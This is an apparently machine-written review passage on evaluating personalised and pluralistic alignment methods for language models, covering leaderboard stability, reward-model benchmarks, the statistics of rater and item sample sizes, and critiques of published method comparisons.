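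Other coverage scores use different units, so their values can't be compared with OvertonBench's. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a method that splits people's written answers into separate claims and counts how many a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer claims when they had information about the user's beliefs, so a system that adapts to its user could score higher on per-user accuracy but lower on coverage.

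Coverage scores also depend on which language model judges whether an answer implies a given viewpoint. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the average score of one existing method, Modular Pluralism, was about 31 with one judging model and 60 with another. The paper's own method scored higher than the methods it was compared with in every configuration, so the ranking was more stable than the scores.

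### A leaderboard for people who disagree

Leaderboards usually combine everyone's votes into one ranking. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) fits a Bradley-Terry score to each language model from visitors' choices. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a ranking can hide, using two imaginary populations that compare six models, a to f.

In the first population, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different ranking, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. In both populations, the earlier letter wins every pairwise vote 60% to 40%, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models alphabetically. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the first try only the three models they like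 least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability. A ranking's top k models are stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all of them. In the first population, a top three of a, b and c is unstable because 40% of people prefer f to all three, which is above the 33% limit. Replacing c with f makes the top three stable. A ranking is stable if its top k is stable for every k.

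The team's algorithm builds a set of models in rounds. It chooses a few models that serve many users well, sets aside the users they represent, and chooses the next few for the remaining users. The algorithm needs several votes from each user, because pairwise totals can't distinguish the two populations above.

The team proves that a version of the algorithm keeps the share of dissatisfied users to at most a constant multiple of 1/k. The constant is about 16 for a set of k models and about 64 for a full ranking. For a ranking, the limit of 64/k is above 100% when k is below 64, so the proof guarantees nothing about a leaderboard of 20 models. The evidence that the method works at that size comes from simulation.

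The team simulated users ranking the top 20 models on LMArena, with one type of user for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Users of each type had rankings close to the Bradley-Terry ranking for that category. When users closely followed their type, the ordinary ranking was unstable at the top four and top five. With moderate variation it was unstable only at the top five, and with high variation it was stable. Both of the team's ranking algorithms were stable throughout. The team invented these users from averages for prompt categories, so the simulation doesn't show how often real people are left out.

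Local stability is useful when people can choose among several systems, but it can't help a developer who must deploy only one. At k = 1, the condition allows up to 100% of users to prefer another model, so any choice is stable, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh the majority against the minority. The algorithm also chooses which models each user compares next, so researchers can't run it on a fixed set of recorded votes. They could run it on a testbed whose evaluator can judge any pair of responses for any user.

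### Do better predictions lead to better responses?

Accuracy on stored pairs helps developers only if methods that predict choices better also lead to better responses. A team at the University of California, Davis, designed the benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* partly to test this.

The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society. Each question comes with a rubric of about five points that the person asking wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, neither as a revision of the other. It was told to follow the rubric for the preferred response and to avoid it for the rejected one.

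Five people rated all 5,660 responses from 1 to 5, and the team regenerated those that the raters found unsatisfactory. The preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the personal rubric, and the rejected ones averaged about 1.5. For factuality, relevance and helpfulness, the preferred responses averaged 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. General quality was therefore close but not equal, with the preferred responses scoring 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on all three measures in every subject area.

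The results suggest that this difference matters. The first row below is for the best general-purpose model, which was given the question and the two responses but no information about the user. The other rows are for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, in the versions without a user profile.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 59% | 58% | 61% |
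| GPO | 59% | 67% | 68% |
| VPL | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| PAL | 49% | 49% | 51% |

If the responses differed only in how well they suited the individual, a model that knew nothing about the user would be right about half the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right about three quarters of the time without that knowledge, so many pairs contain some other clue. The paper explains this by saying that personal rubrics often overlap with what most people want, such as practical advice. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the responses. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time. The paper treats this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but that accuracy is well above the 50% expected by chance. When Gemini 3 Flash received the rubric, it was right 98% to 99% of the time, so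 the part of the score that reflects personalisation lies mostly between 76% and 99%.

The personalised methods' low scores are weak evidence against them. Each user in the benchmark has only one question, so these methods had no past choices to learn from, and the team had to alter them. For example, the team replaced PAL's weights for each user with a network that predicts the weights from a profile. Adding profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject on the 8B model, by up to 7 points for PAL. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, pooled Bradley-Terry reached 69% to 71% without profiles and got slightly worse with them.

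### Six reward models

To test whether accuracy predicts better responses, the team used six general-purpose reward models to improve a small chatbot, Qwen2.5 0.5B, in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot wrote 16 responses to each question and the reward model picked one. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of the trial-and-error training described earlier, the chatbot learned to write responses that the reward model scored highly. An LLM judge scored the final responses against each user's rubric. The unmodified chatbot averaged 0.136.

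| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model led to the best responses with both best-of-N and PPO, but the least accurate one came a close second each time. Accuracy on Personalized RewardBench had a rank correlation with response quality of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14, for Ryan and colleagues' filtered versions of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. On this basis, *Personalized RewardBench* calls its accuracy score a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a chatbot.

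The evidence doesn't support that claim. Six models ranked at random would show a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper's confidence intervals for each model's accuracy are narrow, but that doesn't make up for having only six models. The PPO runs also had no penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, and two of the six made it worse than before training. The PPO ranking may therefore reflect which reward models were hardest to exploit. None of the six was a personalised model, so the experiment can't show whether predicting individual users' choices better leads to responses that suit those users better.

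### Personalised reward models as guides

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, did test personalised reward models. They argue that training a separate chatbot for each user costs too much, so they used reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model influences a shared chatbot as it writes. At each step, the system considers the most likely next word fragments and picks the one with the highest value of

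log π(fragment) + λ · r(fragment, user)

where π is the chatbot's probability for the fragment, r is the user's reward and λ sets how much the reward matters.

The team measured how often this combined score, added up over a whole response, still ranks the user's preferred response above the rejected one, and called this policy accuracy. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe predicted 83% of choices by itself and had a policy accuracy of 81%. A simple method with a separate small network for each user fell from 77% to between 50% and 55%, which was worse than using the chatbot's own probabilities with no reward. PAL was the most accurate reward model, at 87%, but it didn't support this kind of decoding. Across methods, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.36 for the smallest chatbot and 0.09 for the two larger ones.

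These figures are similar to those from *Personalized RewardBench*, although Rezk and colleagues conclude that reward accuracy "fails catastrophically" as a way to choose a method. They too compared only a few methods, about eight on the Reddit data, so their correlations are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 reward models.

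Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses, so the team also built Pref-LaMP, which has the system write titles for research abstracts. The team then compares these with the authors' own titles. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points led to titles of almost the same quality. With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, putting a few of the user's relevant past choices in the prompt beat the best reward model by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words.

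This is more direct evidence that a more accurate reward model may not produce better responses, but it comes from an unusual task. The rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can do well by matching titles to topics without learning anything about the author's style. ROUGE-1 also gives a low score to a good title that uses different words from the reference title. Reward-guided decoding uses reward models to score unfinished text, which many were not trained to do. Some of them might work better with best-of-N selection, which Rezk and colleagues rejected because it is slow.

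A testbed can use accuracy on stored pairs to decide which method best predicts people's choices. If the purpose is to find the method that gives people better responses, the testbed has to generate responses with each method the way developers would use it, and have the evaluator judge them. It shouldn't use accuracy to screen out methods beforehand, because that would have first eliminated the reward model that came second in both of the Davis team's tests.

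## How many people and ratings does a reliable comparison need?

A lead of a few points may disappear when a new group of people judges the same two methods. Chance affects a comparison through which people took part, which items they judged (an item is a prompt with its candidate responses), and how consistently each person judged. Extra ratings from the same people don't reduce the error that comes from which people took part, so the total number of ratings is a poor guide to reliability.

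### The error in a lead

Suppose methods X and Y both predict users' choices. Each choice counts as +1 if only X predicts it, −1 if only Y does, and 0 otherwise. The average, D, is X's lead in accuracy. If all users judge equally many items and all items have equally many judges, the variance of D is

Var(D) = σ²(users)/U + σ²(items)/I + σ²(rest)/N

U is the number of users, I the number of items and N the number of choices. σ(users) is the standard deviation of X's true lead across users, and σ(items) is its standard deviation across items. σ(rest) is the remaining variation, which combines people's inconsistency with their particular reactions to particular items. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in D, is the square root of the variance.

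Asking the same people about the same items again reduces only the part of the variance that comes from people answering inconsistently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a similar case in which a language model answers each question several times and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and six reduce it by five ninths, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

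Miller treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger imaginary set. The item term matters even when every method runs on the same prompts, because readers want to know how the methods would do on other prompts. Someone interested only in the testbed's own prompts can leave the item term out.

The formula also assumes that both methods are tested on the same users and items. Suppose each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points between users, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two methods. The lead then has a standard deviation of about 10 points. If researchers tested the methods on separate groups, it would be 17 points, and each group would need nearly three times as many users for the same precision. Miller recommends paired comparisons for this reason, though he understates the benefit in one example, giving a one-third reduction in variance for a correlation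 of 0.5 when his formula gives a half.

### Five users or 500

If X's lead has a standard deviation of 10 points across users, the average lead among five users has a standard error of at least 10/√5 ≈ 4.5 points, however many pairs each user judges. With 500 users, this part of the error falls to 0.45 points. The Reddit experiment of Dong and colleagues had five annotators, so it could measure a lead precisely for those five people and still provide little information about anyone else.

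Collecting more pairs per user also helps, but each additional pair helps less. Suppose X and Y make different predictions on 20% of pairs and every user judges different items. The variance of a single score is then about 0.20, of which 0.01 comes from differences between users and 0.19 from everything else. The table shows four ways to collect 5,000 choices.

| Users | Test pairs per user | Standard error of the lead |
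|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 100 | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 10 | 0.76 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 points |

The last design has the smallest error but leaves a personalisation method no choices to learn from. If every new user first makes 15 choices for the method to learn from, and all choices cost the same, the best number of test pairs per user is √(15 × 0.19/0.01), or about 17. With 17 test pairs each, a study needs about 67 users for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a lead of 3 points takes about 185 users, and a lead of 1 point takes about 1,660.

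These numbers depend on the assumed spread of 10 points, which researchers would have to estimate in a pilot study. Five users are also too few to estimate the spread. If their leads have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 6 to 29 points.

Each group that gets its own score needs enough people. To detect a 3-point lead within a minority that makes up 20% of the population, a study needs about 185 people from that minority, which means recruiting about 925 people at random or oversampling the minority. Having few people per group also biases the worst-off group's score downwards. If a method's true accuracy is 70% for each of ten groups and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 65% on average.

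A testbed can easily include thousands of simulated users, but drawing more users from PersonalLLM's ten reward models doesn't show whether a result would hold with ten different reward models.

Researchers can compare users with one another if they all judge a shared block of items, and similar arithmetic gives the size this block needs to be. If the lead has a standard deviation of 10 points between items and everyone judges the same 20 items, the standard error can't fall below 2.2 points, however many users there are. With 100 items, the limit is 1 point. A block of 100 is also large enough for a rough comparison of two users' tastes. If they agree on 60% of pairs, the standard error of that percentage is 5 points with 100 shared pairs and 11 points with 20.

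### More items or more raters per item?

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 items, or have 100 people each rate the same ten items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-step simulation to compare such designs, because almost no dataset has both many items and many raters per item.

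1. They fit a statistical model to a real dataset. It describes how average ratings vary between items and how ratings vary within an item.
2. They use it to generate human ratings, along with responses from two imaginary AI models. Model A draws its responses from the same distribution as the people, so it is as good as a model can be. Model B draws from a slightly distorted version.
3. They calculate how much closer A is to the people than B, and repeat the process thousands of times.
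4. They do the same after randomly mixing the responses of A and B, to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. A design is better if the real gap stands out more clearly from these chance gaps.

The best way to divide the budget between items and ratings depended on the score. For mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the people's mean response, moving the budget towards as many as 100 ratings per item helped. With 1,000 items, a significant result on this score required at least 25 raters per item. Another score, the number of items on which A was closer to the people than B, benefited more from extra items. Additional raters seldom change this count. For example, if A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A is still closer when a better estimate raises its error to 0.11.

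*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to categorical ratings. It compared accuracy, which here means matching the most common human answer, with total variation, which measures how far the proportions of the model's answers are from those of the human answers. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

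| Ratings to imitate | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters in 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
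| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026), two members of the team, advise using more items to match the majority and more raters to capture the range of opinion. They say the usual three to five raters per item are often too few.

The broad pattern is plausible, but the exact numbers are poor targets for a testbed. With 240 raters per item, a budget of 250 ratings covers only one tweet. That can be enough in the simulation because the distortion that makes B worse doesn't depend on the subject. But a real method might do well on cooking and badly on religion, and one item can't reveal that. The table also uses a fairly large simulated difference between A and B, so comparing more similar methods would take more ratings. The team has not tested its recommendations on new data because it could not afford to collect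 any.

### The same raters on many items

Both studies treat each item's ratings as if they came from different people. But someone who judges 50 items may be strict on all of them, and that error doesn't average out across items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by resampling real ratings with replacement instead of fitting a statistical model.

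Two ways of drawing the data were compared on DICES, in which all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. The first draws a set of conversations and a set of raters, and uses all of those raters' verdicts on all of those conversations. The second draws new raters for each conversation, so the sample doesn't preserve each person's habits across conversations. Both methods draw one set of ratings to represent the humans and a second set, on the same conversations, to represent model A. Model B's ratings are drawn in the same way as model A's, but a fixed share of them is randomly altered.

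When the share was 30% and the budget was 1,000 ratings, the best number of raters for mean absolute error was 40 if the simulation did not account for who gave each rating and 100 if it tracked raters across items. In the toxicity data, the same people judged all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping those batches together raised the best number of raters from 9 to 20 and the necessary budget from 500 to 1,000 ratings.

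The evidence for a larger budget is stronger than the evidence for the new numbers of raters. With 20% of responses altered, the best number of raters rose only from 80 to 100 on DICES and from 8 to 10 on the toxicity data, while the budget rose from 1,000 to 2,500 on both. Above ten raters, the simulations tried only 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so they can't locate the best number precisely. They also drew raters with replacement, so the same person can be counted more than once. According to Homan and colleagues, each toxicity comment had five raters, so a simulated panel of 20 contains at most five different people. A panel of 100 drawn from DICES contains about 69 different people on average.

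### Why translators gave the opposite answer

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend a single rating per item. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems on 181 documents, with three translators for each document. They then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They considered a design stable if the significant differences between systems in one simulated study usually went in the same direction in another. Rating each document once was consistently more stable than rating half as many documents twice.

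The formula for the variance explains this result. Suppose a fixed budget of N ratings covers I items with K ratings each, so that I = N/K. The item and remaining terms then add up to

(K · σ²(items) + σ²(rest)) / N

A second rating per item doubles the first part and leaves the second part unchanged, so K = 1 is best for estimating an average lead. This comparison leaves out the number of people. Riley and colleagues used the same six or seven translators per language pair in both designs, so their result is no reason to recruit fewer people.

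Riley and colleagues also found that having one translator judge every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability for English–German, compared with assigning translations without grouping. A strict translator then lowers the scores of all the systems, which affects their ranking less. The raters were trained experts applying a common standard, and the researchers caution that their advice may apply less well in other settings.

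Predicting the spread of opinion is different because the target for each item is itself an estimate. Suppose that on every item, 60% of people prefer response A, and that one method correctly predicts 60% while another predicts 75%. The table gives their average absolute errors when the testbed estimates the true share from different numbers of raters.

| Raters per item | Error of the 60% prediction | Error of the 75% prediction |
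|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0.15 |

With one rater per item, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, and the worse method scores better. Adding items would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Squared error avoids this reversal because using few raters increases both methods' errors by the same amount. In this example, about 335 ratings give an 80% chance of detecting the better method, whether from 335 items with one rater each or 34 items with ten. *Forest vs Tree* did not test squared error, so its findings in favor of large panels may not apply to testbeds that use it.

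For personalisation, the target is each user's own choice, so one rating per item is enough. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proves that comparing predictions with one rater at a time gives an unbiased estimate of expected agreement with a randomly chosen rater, while comparing them with a majority vote can bias that estimate. If 60% of people prefer A, a method that always predicts A agrees with 60% of individuals, but with 65% of majority votes among three people and nearly all majority votes in large groups.

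Testing whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators may take fewer items than measuring how good it is. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), judges that passed the test with 300 items usually also passed with about 100, though the underlying score was still changing, especially on datasets where people often disagreed. The paper recommends at least 100 items.

### Resampling users and items

Researchers can estimate the error in a lead from the data by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new dataset from the existing one with replacement, recalculating the lead, and repeating this many times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. Drawing individual verdicts would treat 1,000 choices by one person as if they came from 1,000 people. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses a method that draws users and items separately:

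1. Draw as many users as the dataset has, with replacement.
2. Draw as many items as it has, also with replacement.
3. Keep every verdict by a drawn user on a drawn item. If a user comes up twice and an item three times, that user's verdict on that item counts six times.
4. Calculate the lead, and repeat the whole procedure.

Owen shows that, for Netflix's collection of over 100 million film ratings, the simple method of drawing individual ratings understates the variance from differences between customers by a factor of about 646. It understates the variance from differences between films by a factor of about 56,200.

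The pigeonhole method is not exact either, and Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap can be exact for data of this kind. The method overstates the variance slightly when users and items each have many verdicts, and more when they have few. In the earlier design with 500 users who each judge ten different items, it would make the standard error about 1.5 times as large as it should be. When no two users share an item, as in PERSONA, researchers should resample whole users and keep all their verdicts. Prompts that recur with different responses may still need to be treated separately as items.

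Closely related items should also be grouped when estimating standard errors. Miller describes a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62. Community Alignment's translated prompts should be grouped in the same way, as should paraphrases of one question, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples as a group.

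### Six pairs from one turn

The six preference pairs that researchers derive from one PRISM turn rest on only four ratings. If someone means to rate the responses 80, 60, 50 and 20 but accidentally gives the first one 10, three of the six pairs reverse. A method that misjudges what the user wanted from that conversation may also get several of the pairs wrong at once.

The design effect measures how much such dependence inflates the variance:

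1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts from the same cluster. If ρ is 0.3 within a turn, six pairs have a design effect of 2.5 and provide about as much information as 2.4 independent pairs. Treating them as independent would make the standard error about 37% too small.

Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, calculates a design effect of 3.35 for clusters of 48 items with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation between one user's verdicts in the earlier example is also 0.05 (0.01/0.20), so 48 pairs from each user would give about as much information as 14 independent pairs (48/3.35).

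Turns with more responses also get more weight if every pair counts equally. Researchers can correct this by averaging scores within each turn and then across each user's turns. The bootstrap should still draw whole users, because turns by the same person, like pairs from the same turn, are not independent of each other.

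## What have side-by-side comparisons found, and what makes one fair?

Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on the same three datasets, and the best method beat a pooled model by 37 percentage points on one dataset and by 4 on another. The datasets were P-SOUPS, the Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM. From PersonalLLM they took eight simulated users, who each followed a single reward model. For the methods they trained, they used LLaMA-2-7B, an older language model from Meta, as the base model.

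### How much do the users disagree?

Dong and colleagues describe each dataset by how often its users disagree and how well a majority vote predicts each user's choices.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Pairs on which anyone disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Choices a majority vote predicts, by user | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
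| Self-consistency | 100% | 100% | Unknown |

The second row can be misleading, because one unusual user can make most pairs count as disputed. In PersonalLLM, user 8 opposes the majority on 67% of pairs. Only 16% of pairs divide the users more evenly.

The last two rows show how much personalisation could add. P-SOUPS users are perfectly consistent by design, so the possible gain is 41 to 49 points, depending on the user. Dong and colleagues think that real people's consistency is probably no higher than 90%, which would limit the gain for the Reddit annotators to at most 3 to 9 points. In PersonalLLM, the possible gain is 7 points for the most typical user and 67 for user 8.

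The Reddit estimate is rough for two reasons. First, the majority vote seems to include the vote of the person whose choice it predicts. If five people voted by coin toss, each would still agree with the majority 69% of the time. A vote among the other annotators would be a fairer baseline and would probably leave more room for improvement.

The 90% limit is also a guess. Dong and colleagues base it on the 0.7 to 0.9 range that survey researchers look for in Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to related questions agree, not how often they repeat an answer.

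Even a measured rate of self-consistency would need converting into a limit on a model's accuracy. If someone gives their usual answer on each pair with probability q, two independent answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², but a model that always predicts the usual answer is right with probability q. A match rate of 90% then allows an accuracy of about 95%. If the person is instead certain about 80% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, the match rate and the best possible accuracy are both 90%. A self-consistency of 90% therefore puts the limit between 90% and 95%.

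### Eight methods on three datasets

The table gives the share of choices that each method predicted after training on the most data.

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Language model prompted with three of the user's past choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
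| Pooled reward model with the user's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| One reward model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| P-RLHF's learned user embeddings, in a reward model | 86% | 88% | 68% |

User embeddings did best on all three datasets. Dong and colleagues report that the largest difference between methods was 36%, which matches the gap on P-SOUPS between user embeddings and a plain user ID in the prompt. The only information either method is given about the person choosing is their identity, so the difference must come from how the methods represent and learn that information.

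Sharing data between users improved on separate reward models by up to 6 points, but the result depended on the amount of data. With 1,000 training pairs from P-SOUPS, separate models predicted 74% of choices and user embeddings, which share data, predicted 55%. With 10,000 pairs, user embeddings predicted 83% and separate models 79%. Sharing may have done worse with less data because a shared model needs many examples to distinguish users with opposite tastes.

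Dong and colleagues attribute the similar scores on the Reddit data to the limited room for personalisation. But the pooled model predicted only 64% of choices, about 20 percentage points below the majority vote, and did no better than a general-purpose reward model not trained on the Reddit data. The methods may have scored alike because they all predicted poorly which summaries most annotators liked. LoRe and PAL did much better on Reddit summaries in the comparison by Rezk and colleagues, though not necessarily for the same annotators.

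### Normalised gain

A gain of 5 points is a small achievement when 50 are available and a large one when only 6 are. Dong and colleagues don't calculate a score that allows for this, but their definition of room suggests one:

normalised gain = (method − pooled) / (limit − pooled)

All three terms are accuracies. A normalised gain of 0 means the method did no better than the pooled model, and 1 means it achieved all the possible improvement. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the pooled model's accuracy in place of chance agreement.

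The table applies it to the user embeddings. The last row uses the middle of the majority vote's range as the pooled accuracy.

| Dataset | Pooled | User embeddings | Limit | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 49% | 86% | 100% | 37 points | 0.73 |
| PersonalLLM | 74% | 88% | 100% | 14 points | 0.54 |
| Reddit, trained pooled model | 64% | 68% | 90% | 4 points | 0.15 |
| Reddit, majority vote | 84% | 68% | 90% | −16 points | −2.67 |

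Normalised gain is useful for comparing results on the two simulated datasets. The method gained more than twice as many points on P-SOUPS as on PersonalLLM, but it achieved a fairly similar share of the possible improvement on each.

The two Reddit rows show how much the score depends on the choice of pooled baseline. A poorly trained pooled model scores far below the limit, so a method can improve on it by learning what everyone likes. Suppose a method predicts 80% of choices correctly and the limit is 90%. Its normalised gain is 0.67 against a pooled model at 60%, but only 0.33 against a better-trained one at 75%.

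The normalised gain is also unstable when the limit is close to the pooled model's accuracy. If the pooled model is at 84% and the limit is 87%, a chance error of 1.5 points in the method's accuracy changes the normalised gain by 0.5. If the estimated limit falls below the pooled accuracy, the normalised gain changes sign and a more accurate method scores lower. Researchers should therefore publish the three accuracies alongside the normalised gain, and leave it out if the gap between the limit and the pooled accuracy is no larger than the error in measuring that gap.

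### The minority user

Dong and colleagues also report accuracy for each PersonalLLM user. The pooled model predicted only 35% of user 8's choices, so reversing its predictions would have been more accurate.

| Method | Average over eight users | User 8 | Worst-served user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 72% | 35% | 35% |
| GPO | 72% | 81% | 46% |
| One reward model per user | 81% | 71% | 71% |
| User embeddings | 84% | 57% | 57% |

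User embeddings had the best average, but separate models did better for the worst-off user. GPO was the best method for user 8 but predicted fewer than half the choices of two other users.

VPL's accuracy matches the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users. VPL may be ignoring its user code, a failure that Kim and Kim describe. But two separately trained models would seldom match so closely for eight users, so someone may have copied one row of results into the other by mistake. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence about what a working version of VPL can do for a minority.

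### New users

Dong and colleagues also used PersonalLLM to test methods on new users, giving them 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs from each person. GPO correctly predicted 83% of choices after 30 pairs and 85% after 100. Reward models trained on each person's full data also predicted 85%, while the pooled model predicted 74%. Using the reward model of the most similar known user gave 73% to 75%, no real improvement on the pooled model.

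This is a strong result for GPO, but Dong and colleagues tested new users only on PersonalLLM. On P-SOUPS, GPO correctly predicted just 51% of known users' choices even after training on 50,000 pairs, so its success with new users may not carry over to populations with sharply opposed tastes.

One competing method was also weak. It trained the pooled model further on the new user's pairs, but for only one pass, although Dong and colleagues had tried up to 100 passes for known users when data were scarce. The extra training lowered accuracy to 71–73%, and more passes might have given a better result.

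### Does personalisation make reward models less safe?

Dong and colleagues warn of a "personalization tax" of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. They took a general-purpose reward model, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks good responses above bad ones. (RewardBench is a general test, unlike the similarly named Personalized RewardBench.) These are the results after training on P-SOUPS:

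| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| One per user | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| Pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |

The per-user models lost 20 points on ordinary chat, 10 on safety and 7 on reasoning. The pooled model did worse than the per-user models on all four tests, and the same was true after training on PersonalLLM and on the Reddit summaries, so the results don't support blaming the loss on personalisation. A more likely cause is further training on narrow or contradictory preferences, which affects any method that uses such data.

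After training on the Reddit data, the per-user models scored 93% on safety and 84% on reasoning, about the same as before. A comparison that reports a loss of general ability should include a pooled model trained on the same pairs, because comparing only with the original model can't separate the effect of personalising from the effect of the data.

### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues compared methods using real people's choices. They built their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, by filtering Chatbot Arena and PRISM in three steps to keep the data they considered most useful for testing personalisation.

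| Preference pairs left (users) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions on which reasonable people might differ | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which five LLM judges were not unanimous | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The paper gives the final number of PRISM users as 720 in some places and 723 in others. GPT-4o mini carried out the second step, and its decisions matched the team's labels 83% of the time. For each user, the team had a method learn that person's tastes from the earliest 70% of the pairs and tested it on the latest 30%. This order prevents a method from using later conversations to predict earlier ones.

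The third step makes comparisons between LLM judges and other methods unfair. Suppose a judge on the panel is right on 70% of all pairs, and the panel is unanimously right on 50% and unanimously wrong on 10%. After the team removes those unanimous pairs, the judge is right on only half of the rest. Llama 3.3 70B was on the panel and was also one of the judges the team later tested. The filter may lower reward models' scores less, because they were not on the panel and may make different mistakes.

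With no information about the user, the best method was an ordinary pooled reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted 68% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 64% on PRISM. GPO, VPL and PAL predicted 54% to 58%.

But the pooled model had far more training data than GPO, VPL and PAL. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, which included 23,025 training examples from Chatbot Arena. The other three methods apparently learned from the filtered training users. Chatbot Arena had only 23 of these, or roughly 230 pairs at the benchmark's average of about ten per person. The comparison therefore can't show whether the pooled model did better because of its method or because it was trained on about a hundred times as much data.

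In a fairer test, the team gave the strong pooled model information about the user by adding SynthesizeMe's personas, and in some runs example choices, to its training and test data. The best version beat the original pooled model in three of six combinations of dataset and model size, but all the improvements were within the margin of error. Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small benefit when PRISM's participants judged new conversations.

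### Do the same baselines get the same scores?

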